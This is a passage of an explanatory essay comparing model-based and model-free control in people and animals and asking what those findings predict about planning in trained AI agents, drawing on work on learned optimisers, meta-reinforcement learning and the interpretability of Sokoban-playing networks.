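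Repetition alone cannot explain the model-free pattern in the two-step task either. It would make people equally likely to repeat a choice after a win and after a loss, but they repeat it more often after a win. If habits store no values, this effect of reward must come from something else, perhaps values that are not part of habits or a memory of the last result.

### Why practice often fails to create habits in people

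If practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, people who have practised for longer should respond less to devaluation. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found that people who had trained for one day worked less for a snack after eating their fill of it, but people who had trained for three days did not.

De Wit and colleagues (2018) then reported five failed attempts to create habits through extra practice, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. In the other three, people learned to avoid unpleasant outcomes or earn rewards. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

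One explanation is that people had formed habits but had enough time to override them. To test this, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had people practise for four days which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the correct keys. People learned the new keys easily, but when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds of seeing a symbol, they often pressed the old key. More practice made the old response available sooner. Luque and colleagues (2020) also found that long, consistent training interfered when people later had to respond differently.

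These successes show that repetition can prepare a response that conflicts with what the person is trying to do, and that a test can easily miss this if it gives people time to respond. However, Hardwick and colleagues changed the correct response rather than the value of an outcome, so their experiment does not replace a successful devaluation test. Their result could also reflect a well-practised skill that takes time to revise, and it does not show whether the old response had a stored value.

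Habits are hard to create, whereas model-free effects on choice appear without practice, which is a problem for equating habit with model-free control. In the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, rewards affected people's choices in the model-free way from the start of the first session. Practice does not seem to strengthen this effect much either. Economides and colleagues found more planning after three days, and *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports little effect of training in either direction. The model-free pattern therefore does not behave like a habit that people build up through repetition.

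Comparisons between people suggest the same thing. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) reports that people who respond more to devaluation also tend to show more model-based control in tasks like the two-step task. Researchers have had much more trouble finding a similar link between habits and model-free control. The two-step task may therefore be a reasonable measure of goal-directed control but a poor measure of habit.

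### More than two dimensions

Collins and Cockburn argue that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover several processes that can vary separately. To plan, a person has to identify a goal, search a model for a way to reach it, and act on the result. If any of these steps fails, the person may look model-free. So an experimenter who finds that a treatment reduces planning still knows little about what the treatment changed.

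This applies even to the load experiments. Remembering two numbers could stop people from looking ahead, but it could also make them forget where they last won or pay less attention to the transition. Any of these would weaken the interaction between reward and transition. The experiments show that load disrupts something planning needs, but they don't show what.

Working memory can also produce behaviour that looks model-free. A player who remembers only the last result, and who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, looks much like a fast model-free learner. Collins and Cockburn suspect that when people seem to learn values within a few trials, they are often using memory in this way, while the learning linked to dopamine is slower.

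How a person divides the world into situations matters just as much. The phase-tracking agent looks like a planner because it treats "pink phase" and "blue phase" as different situations. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that a model-free system can also include hunger or a current goal in its description of the situation. A rat that had often pressed the lever both when hungry and when full could store a separate value for each state. It would then press less after a meal without predicting that pressing brings food.

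People can also have a model without using it to choose. In the study by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, volunteers took 399 milliseconds to make their second response after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one. They had evidently learned what to expect, but they did not yet use this knowledge in their first choice. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found a similar gap between knowledge and choice in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, which recorded how people moved a computer mouse. People can also use a model after they receive a reward. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* describes people inferring which of several possible causes led to a reward, then using that inference to guide how they update their stored values.

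With a long enough list of processes, a researcher can explain almost any pattern of choices, so each process needs an experiment in which it predicts something the others do not. Collins could test for value learning because each picture had two wrong keys, and Morris and Cushman could test for sequences because they changed the final screens. The simple division still explains some results that its critics need to account for, such as the extra planning on high-stakes trials and the opposite effects of damage to two regions of the rat brain.

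### Four questions instead of two labels

The original distinction between goal-directed action and habit survives the criticisms, because experimenters can test it without deciding how the brain computes a choice. What does not survive is the inference from one pattern of choices to one of two complete systems. It is more informative to ask what an agent stores, what it predicts, when it does the computation, and what changes its behaviour:

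| Process | What it stores | What it predicts | When it does the main work | What changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Strength of each action in each situation | Nothing | After each action | Repeatedly doing something else |
| Stored values | A value for each action | Total future reward | After each result | New rewards that follow the action |
| Phase tracking | Chance of each phase and the best action in it | Which phase the game is in | After each result | Evidence of a new phase |
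| Action sequences chosen by planning | Sequences and their results | The result of a whole sequence | Before the first action | A change in that result, but not an event partway through |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and rewards | Future states under past behaviour | Partly in advance, partly at the choice | New rewards at once, new transitions after relearning |
| Planning at the moment of choice | Transitions and rewards | Consequences of each possible action | At the choice | Any change it has learned about |

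A single person can combine several of these processes, and the answers can change with practice. Someone learning a route may plan every turn, later choose the whole route as one sequence, and eventually set off along it only because they have done so many times before. Choices directly reveal only the last column. To fill in the others, experimenters need to change one thing at a time, limit how long people have to respond, and look for signs that people know things they don't act on.

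## What does the human evidence predict for trained AI?

People and rats plan under some conditions and rely on stored responses under others. If the same conditions favour the same computations in machines, an agent's training tasks should help predict whether it will pursue explicit goals. A training pressure is a feature of the tasks, rewards or penalties that favours one kind of internal computation over another.

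A delivery robot that always goes to the post room in a 50-room building needs one stored direction for each of the other 49 rooms. If the destination changes from day to day, it needs a direction for every pair of start and destination, or 50 × 49 = 2,450 directions. If each of ten doors may also be open or locked in the morning, there are 1,024 possible layouts, and a complete table would need about 2.5 million directions. A neural network could save space by using similarities between layouts, but a robot that checks the doors and searches for a route needs no table of directions.

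### Five predictions

The table applies this reasoning to the findings on people and rats. The predictions are inferences from those findings, not established results about machines.

| What training favours | Human or animal finding | Training condition | Expected behaviour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Heavily trained rats often keep working for food they no longer want | Long training on a fixed task with a fixed goal | The agent does well until something changes, then repeats its old actions | It switches at once to a goal or route it has never practised |
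| Stored predictions | People adapt better to new rewards than to new transitions | Many goals in a world that stays the same | The agent pursues a new goal at once, but follows outdated routes when the world changes | It adapts equally well to both changes, with no time to relearn |
| Planning | Model-based control stayed dominant in an experiment with changing mazes | Goals and world both change, and the agent can find out how | The agent finds a good route to a new goal in a new layout at the first attempt | It succeeds on varied training layouts but fails on new ones |
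| Planning only where it pays | People plan more for high stakes when planning raises their earnings | Planning has a price, and some tasks gain more from it than others | The agent plans more where it gains more, and less as the price rises | The amount of planning is unrelated to its benefit or price |
| A mixture | People combine planning with simpler ways of choosing | Broad training on familiar and unfamiliar tasks | The agent passes tests of goal-directedness in some contexts and fails them in others | It passes, or fails, in every context |

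Whether a trained AI comes to rely on stored responses probably depends more on whether its task stays fixed than on how long it trains, since practice alone often fails to create habits in people. *A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* describes a simulated agent that plans until its habit system makes reliable predictions. In most cases, this agent did no worse than one that always planned. Its need for planning declined with experience, but only in a relatively static environment.

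*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn a strategy from the tasks they practise. 140 students played the game in which two pairs of spaceships fly to the same two planets. For one group, the pair stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time, so repeating the last good choice usually worked. For the other group, the pair changed 80% of the time, so they usually had to work out which ship in the new pair led to the better planet. After 125 trials of this, both groups played another 125 in which the pair changed half the time. The group that had practised with frequent changes relied more on model-based control (p < 0.01), although nobody had told either group how often the pair would change.

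This is close to a training pressure, because the groups practiced differently and then took the same test. The effect was modest, at 0.4 standard deviations. The ships never changed destination, so a stored forecast could also explain the effect.

Other experiments show that change does not always favour planning. In *Environmental Statistics and the Trade-Off Between Model-Based and TD Learning in Humans*, Simon and Daw (2011) used simulations to show that model-free learning is at the greatest disadvantage when rewards change quickly but contain little random noise. People shifted their strategies accordingly. In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022) changed the transitions instead. In some blocks of trials, one pair of spaceships swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, and the 126 participants planned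 less in those blocks than in stable ones.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, gave 24 adults a game in which the cash values of coloured tokens changed on every trial. People tended to plan more when they had four options instead of two. However, they fell back on model-free control when they had four options and each choice led to either of two places with equal probability, so that even a perfect model of the game could not predict which place they would reach.

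A changing world should therefore favour planning only if the agent can learn about the changes soon enough to use them. The delivery robot has much more reason to plan if a screen in the lobby shows which doors are locked than if it finds out only when it reaches each door.

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies the cost-benefit rule directly to language-model agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The benefit of a new plan is the improvement in expected future reward over keeping the existing plan. The cost is:

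C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The three terms are the length of the written plan, the delay it causes, and the harm from changing plans too often. Training rewards the agent for decisions that approximate the rule, much as the students learned through practice when the map of ships and planets was worth using. The agent doesn't calculate the benefit before each decision.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

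The people in these experiments could already plan, and the experiments show when they did. A network may have to develop that ability from scratch during training. Even if a task heavily rewards planning, training could produce an agent that relies on a large collection of stored responses because it never learned to plan.

Like a person starting to learn a new task, a language model may already be able to plan before reinforcement learning begins. It first learns to predict text, much of which comes from people who state goals, compare options and explain their plans. Narrow training could then teach it stored responses for one task while leaving its ability to plan intact elsewhere. A researcher who finds planning after reinforcement learning therefore also has to check whether the model could plan beforehand.

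People also differ from trained networks in that they tend to avoid mental effort. A network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of arithmetic at each step whether or not that arithmetic amounts to planning, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps towards better results, doesn't itself penalize mental effort. The prediction that planning grows only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks must therefore rest on a drawback other than effort. Engineers can penalize time or written reasoning. Even if they don't, planning takes up weights that could be used for something else.

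Networks can also learn from far more experience than a person can. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that limits on time, computation and communication shaped human intelligence, and that machines don't have to share them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

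With that much experience, an agent can store answers that a person would have to work out. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve in at most 20 moves by consulting an enormous table of shortest solutions. The fastest human methods use up to a few hundred memorised sequences and take about 50 moves. But more computing power also allows deeper search, so abundant resources don't always favour stored responses. The human evidence can suggest whether a training condition favours planning or stored responses, but not how many goals or layouts a network must be trained on before planning becomes the better solution.

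A network's design may also limit how far ahead it can plan. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer without written reasoning can do no better on a task than the best constant-depth circuit, which on some tasks can only guess.

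Experimenters trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a long series of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128 operations. When the experimenters erased what the models had written, accuracy fell to chance. Erasing the reasoning of larger open models lowered their scores on mathematics benchmarks by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

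These tests did not measure planning, but a long plan also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. A transformer might look a few steps ahead internally and then rely on stored values, like the hurried players who planned only part of the way. For longer plans, it could use written reasoning. The limit on each step does not apply to every transformer, however. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token, which lets them carry out internally some of the steps that an ordinary transformer would have to write down.

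Finally, people learn and act at the same time, while engineers usually freeze a network's weights before deploying it. A person who notices that a habit has stopped working can start to plan, but a frozen network can do this only if it learned in training to recognise when planning is needed. A trained agent's mixture of planning and habit may therefore reflect the conditions it met in training more than those it meets later.

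### Conditions for learned optimisation

Machine-learning researchers have reached some of the same predictions without relying on psychology experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimizer. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. A mesa-optimizer would be planning if it searched by predicting the consequences of its actions.

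Their main argument concerns where the work of finding good actions takes place. The training algorithm can do it in advance by tuning stored responses, or the network can do it afresh in each situation. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose the training algorithm has P bits to spend and there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. If training builds a network that does x bits of search in every situation, building that ability costs f(x) bits. The remaining bits go into tuning, which training has to divide among the N situations. The work that goes into each situation is then:

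(P − f(x)) / N + x

Search becomes more useful as the number of situations grows, because a bit of search helps in all of them and a bit of tuning helps in only one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 10 situations, the best choice is half a bit of search, which raises the total per situation from 100 bits to 100.25. With 100 situations, the best choice is 5 bits of search, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to use all of P for search, which gives 10 bits per situation instead of 1.

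This agrees with the predictions that a fixed task favours stored responses and a varied one favours planning. But the formula is based on the assumption that a search ability is about as hard to build in a varied world as in a uniform one. A network that searches by predicting consequences also needs accurate predictions, which may be harder to learn in a more varied world. That could delay the point at which search becomes worthwhile. Similarly, the players studied by Kim and colleagues stopped planning when the game was both complex and unpredictable.

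Hubinger and colleagues identify several other conditions that should make a learned optimiser more or less likely:

- **Compression:** A search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy, so pressure towards simple solutions favours it.
- **Modelling people:** A network that learns to predict people may learn how they pursue goals, and could reuse that ability to pursue goals of its own.
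- **Reachability:** Training improves a network through small changes, so it may never find a search procedure that brings no benefit until most of its parts are in place.
- **Capacity and memory:** Larger networks can represent more procedures, and a memory lets them continue a calculation over several steps.
- **Time:** A penalty on running time favours working out useful responses during training.
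- **Built-in search:** If engineers supply a search procedure, the network has less need to learn one.

Training that favours compression may produce a general procedure where the human evidence predicts memorisation. Someone who walks through the same maze every day has reason to memorise the turns. But if the maze is very long and training strongly favours short descriptions, a general maze-solving procedure may be simpler than the list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on a single maze could then produce a network that solves all mazes. In the psychological theories, the main disadvantage of planning is the time and effort it takes, so they give no reason to expect this.

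In the formula, N rises whenever a new situation needs a new policy, whether the goal or the layout has changed. These two changes differ in the human evidence, because stored predictions can cover many goals without a new search as long as the layout stays the same.

Hubinger and colleagues expected many networks of the time to learn stored responses, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. Models that write long chains of reasoning now do more of their computation while they run. This makes search during use more practical, but it doesn't show that a model represents its own objective and searches for ways to achieve it.

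### Does being goal-directed mean being model-based?

Shimi raised this question in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* after noticing that a reinforcement-learning textbook links goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning and habit to model-free learning. Shimi compared this with an example from AI safety, in which two programs play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through possible moves and the other looks up each move in a table, but only the one that searches seems to be pursuing a win.

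Rohin Shah, whose essays had prompted the question, replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, but that powerful model-free agents often seem goal-directed too. Shah's examples included AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search procedure removed. Shah saw a smooth range between habit and goal-directedness.

Shah and Shimi also discussed an agent that gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. Shah thought such an agent was somewhat goal-directed even if a programmer had supplied the rule and the agent had no model. Shimi thought an agent that learned the rule itself would probably have inferred it from a model of mazes.

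This agent can find the exit after someone moves the walls, as long as they all connect, so it seems to pass a test in which the world changes. But if the exit loses its value, the agent will still walk there. Adapting to a new layout is therefore not enough to show that an agent acts because it wants and predicts an outcome.

Ashton and Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2022) that model-free agents can have intentions. They start from a legal definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent's reward could count as what it wants. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to bring about that reward, so the resulting policy could count as a belief. They acknowledge that this may stretch the meaning of belief, since the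 agent can't predict the results of its actions.

The argument also uses the training reward to infer what the agent wants, but the finished policy may not represent that reward at all. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. This could help a court decide the purpose of an agent's behaviour, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent would stop if the outcome lost its value.

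Other definitions of goal-directedness don't depend on mechanism. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an approach based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent to the extent that beliefs and desires describe its behaviour well. A related idea is that goal-directed systems adapt to unfamiliar settings. A model-free agent could meet either standard.

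Even so, an agent that can handle many different goals must have learned a good deal about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal made up of as many as n subgoals. They assumed that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By offering the agent either-or goals and observing which one it pursues, an outsider can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most:

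√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens 70% of the time and an agent with δ equal to 0.1, the estimated probability is within 0.23 of the true value if the agent can handle goals with 10 subgoals, and within 0.07 if it can handle goals with 100. An agent that only aims at the next state can be optimal even if its choices give no information about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents in an artificial world of 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. The recovered model is less accurate when the agent behaves randomly.

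The theorem is about what information a policy contains, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that an agent uses that information to plan. A vast table with a good action for every situation and goal would meet the conditions, so an agent could contain a world model in this sense and still never predict a consequence before acting.

Richens and colleagues also conclude, on theoretical grounds, that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. Suppose two things in an agent's environment always change together. The agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which one causes the other, but if something breaks the link, it may need to know.

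In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes a range of ways an agent could have goals. At the clean end, an agent has a distinct representation of its goal and a general ability to work out how to achieve it. At the messy end, its behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate. Carlsmith places people somewhere in between. They can reason about an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a biscuit from the jar without having decided to.

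Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure for speed in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail in cryptocurrency markets. Carlsmith suspects that AI systems at around the human level will also be partly messy. These expectations match three of the predictions in the table, but they aren't independent support, because Carlsmith also draws on observations of people.

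If Carlsmith is right, a small adjustment to the weights may not be enough to give an agent a new goal. There may be no single representation to replace, and training might have to change the agent's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

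## Can a network learn to plan when its training algorithm does not?

In an early study, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a neural network on a version of the two-step task. The trained network's choices showed the pattern that psychologists usually take as a sign of model-based control.

In their version, action A led to a pink state 75% of the time and a blue state 25% of the time, while action B did the reverse. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network played in episodes of ten trials, and at the start of each episode the computer chose at random which state would be the one that gave rewards more often. The 75/25 transitions stayed the same in every episode.

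### Learning in the network's activity

The network had 48 memory units, whose activity carried over from step to step. At every step it received its current state, its last action and its last reward. The experimenters reset the memory between episodes, so the network had to find the good state from scratch each time.

The training algorithm changes the weights slowly, over many episodes. The weights can't usefully record that pink is the good state, because the good state may be blue in the next episode. But they determine how a win or a loss affects the activity of the memory units. If a win in pink leaves a trace in that activity, and the trace makes the network choose A next time, the network gets more reward, so training favours weights that produce such traces. The network can then learn about the current episode through changes in its activity, without needing further changes to its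 weights.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the weights and letting the network play new episodes. Its choices still followed the model-based pattern, with no sign of a model-free influence. Without the reward as an input, the network performed at chance.

A network trained this way can learn a strategy quite unlike the algorithm that trained it. In another of their experiments, the network had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first, which gives 0.55 on average, and then the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other levers one by one until the best turns up yields only 11 on average.

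Neither result requires planning. The eleventh lever was the informative one in every episode, so pulling it first could be a fixed response. In the two-step task, the network could estimate which state is currently good and apply a fixed rule, as the phase-tracking agent of Akam and colleagues does. Wang and colleagues suspected their network worked this way.

To rule this out, experimenters would have to change the transitions too, as Akam and colleagues suggested. Wang and colleagues thought that more varied training might produce something closer to real model-based control. They pointed to a 2007 experiment by Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks (networks with this kind of memory) trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, which computes values from a model.

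In 2018, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a faster kind of learning. If they are right, some of the model-based behaviour of human players may come from a system trained by model-free learning.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

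Stronger evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 randomly generated levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

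The network's memory has the same layout as the board. For each square, the network stores a set of numbers, which it updates using the numbers for neighbouring squares. It has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move. Guez and colleagues built in no search procedure and no model of the game, although a memory shaped like the board suits a puzzle played on a grid.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Three other designs, which had built-in structures for planning, solved between 56% and 84%. The network's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four.

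Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and perform better with more time to compute. To test the effect of extra time, they made the trained network take no action for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it could keep computing while the board stayed the same. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network whose memory was not laid out as a grid did not improve with the extra steps.

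This behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also work better when the network has more time to apply them. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell which it was using.

### Reading a plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of the same design and looked for plans, some evaluation of those plans, and an effect of the plans on behaviour. They guessed that a plan would be a map with information about the future stored at each square.

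Bush and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a specified piece of information from a network's activity. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. For comparison, they also trained probes on the contents of the board itself.

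The table gives the F1 score of each probe on the network's second layer, averaged over the five possible answers. An F1 score of 1 means the probe found every case of an answer with no false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | Using the network's activity at the square | Using the board at the square | Using the board at the square and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next step onto the square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
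| Next push of a box off the square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The network's activity therefore contains much more information about the future than a probe can get from the nearby squares. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to read out the network's next ten actions as a list, such as "left, left, up", but these did only a little better than probes trained on the board. The network seems to represent its plan more as directions attached to squares of the board than as a list of moves.

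When Bush and colleagues drew the arrows at successive moments, they saw several routes growing at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box and target. A longer route that left the corridor clear replaced the first one within a few rounds of computation.

The experimenters also added walls after the first step, in levels designed so that the new wall blocked the planned route. In the examples they show, the network replaced the blocked route with a longer one. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but kept to the longer route in others. These changes resemble transition revaluation, except that the network's input shows the new layout immediately. A stored forecast of the old route would still lead through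 the new wall, so the successful revisions suggest planning, although they come from a few handmade levels.

Another set of levels varied the length of a corridor. The player starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at the far end. To avoid this mistake, a plan that grows backwards from the far end has to reach the entrance before the player moves. Longer corridors should therefore require more thinking time, and they did. The network solved at least half of the levels without any extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long.

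### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan and watched what the player did. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the activity pattern that their probe had learned to classify as "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a step or a push in that direction.

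An edit counted as a success if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, the experimenters added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar strength. They tested 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route.

| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
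|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results varied widely between untrained probes, so the comparison is clearest in the third layer. Edits could also replace extra steps. In 200 levels where the network had to keep a corridor clear, it failed every time without extra steps. When the experimenters wrote the missing part of the plan into its activity, it solved levels without them.

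Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The plans became readable early, during the same period that the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the network uses these plans when it gets more time.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar timetable in a network they trained themselves. Most of the benefit of extra thinking appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit kept growing on hard levels until about 200 million steps, but it slowly shrank on medium levels, perhaps because the network had learned better rules of thumb for when to think.

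They tested their probes on hard levels, which require longer plans than most handmade levels. The probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan made a box go in the chosen direction 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box obviously stuck. Editing the player's own route had much less effect, and the corresponding figures were 7% and 21%. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes should go and then work out how the player can get behind them.

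The network also learned to gain time without help from the experimenters. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost points with each step. These circles tended to begin when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved faster during them than during other steps. Making the network stand still for six steps before it could move removed about 75% of the early circles. When a later version of the training penalized standing still less than walking, the network replaced many of its circles with pauses.

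### How the circuit builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network's three layers each store 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 "channels", each covering the whole board. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high number at a square means that a box reaching that square will go right from there.

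Suppose a box has a target a few squares to its right. Weights that respond to the picture of the board raise the numbers in the push-right channel near the box and near the target. Other weights then spread high numbers from square to square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After a few rounds the two lines of high numbers meet, and together they form the route. The weights for going straight are larger than the weights for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

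A wall in the way of a route contributes a negative number. The same weights carry this number back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow in their place. When two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The spreading weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a model of the game, which the network learned rather than being given.

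To check that the 59 channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from previous rounds. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they instead erased what the other 37 channels had stored, and by 41.3% when they did this to a random 37 of the 59. Changing the numbers in the channels for box and player movements redirected the player's next move in 88% of cases.

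Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to extend it to a larger board. Routes across a large board tend to fade before they are complete, so the researchers multiplied the spreading weights by 1.4. The network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The network predicts where pushes will take the boxes and lets possible routes compete before it acts, which is enough to count as planning in the sense used here. This differs from textbook search, in which a program lists several complete plans, gives each a value and picks the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for stored values of competing plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a form of search, because the network finds faults in its routes and replaces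 them. The two groups disagree partly about what "search" means.

It is harder to say how goal-directed the network is. It builds its routes backward from the targets, so it represents the outcome it brings about. But its only input is the board, and a target that no longer earned points would look the same, so the ordinary devaluation test can't work on it while its weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues' network, by contrast, receives its rewards and adjusts to them but may not plan. An experimenter could try weakening the Sokoban network's internal marker for one target to see whether the network stops sending boxes there.

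### How far the result extends

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and spreading weights in four more networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues' network also came from a separate training run, but Garriga-Alonso belongs to both groups, so their findings are not fully independent.

Bush and colleagues also found readable plans in two other designs, a network with one layer that runs nine times before each move and a network with nine layers that run once. Five extra thinking steps let the one-layer network solve 0.8% more of the medium levels and the nine-layer network 5.3% more. They also found plans in an ordinary 24-block network with no memory, where the routes developed from one block to the next. Its plans were correct by the tenth block in two of the four levels they show.

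The evidence is weaker in another game, a small version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the player as it eats food. The original probe found little sign of a plan, but when the experimenters limited it to the next 16 steps, it could predict which squares the player would visit. The network may plan only a short way ahead in this game, which would make sense because the ghosts keep moving. However, the experimenters did not edit these plans to see whether behaviour changed. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

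### A model that nobody reads

Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can recover a model of the world from a capable agent's choices. Their theorem covers far more agents than these experiments do, because it applies regardless of the agent's design or training algorithm.

The proof uses choices between two goals. For example, a robot faces a door that opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes the handle. An outsider offers it a choice of goals for its next ten tries: "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". The robot presses one of two buttons to show which goal it is pursuing. When k is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent robot chooses it. When k is 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot switches to that goal. The outsider can infer from the value of k at which the robot switches that the door opens about 70%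 of the time.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, that its rules never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. In the original version, the agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. The agent must also accept new goals as instructions, including sequences of subgoals and choices between them.

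An unreliable agent can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long goals. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 1,000 subgoals, the theorem's formula implies that an outsider could still estimate the probability of a transition that happens 70% of the time to within 0.07. For rare events, however, the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. If a transition happens 1% of the time, and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 100 subgoals, the permitted error is 0.015, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

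The theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because a player who pushes a box into a corner can never return to the earlier state, and because the network has only one kind of goal and can't switch to another on request. The experiments and the theorem therefore support different claims, and neither proves the other.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans. The outsider would recover the same model whether the robot chose its button by predicting how often the door will open or had stored a response to each question during training.

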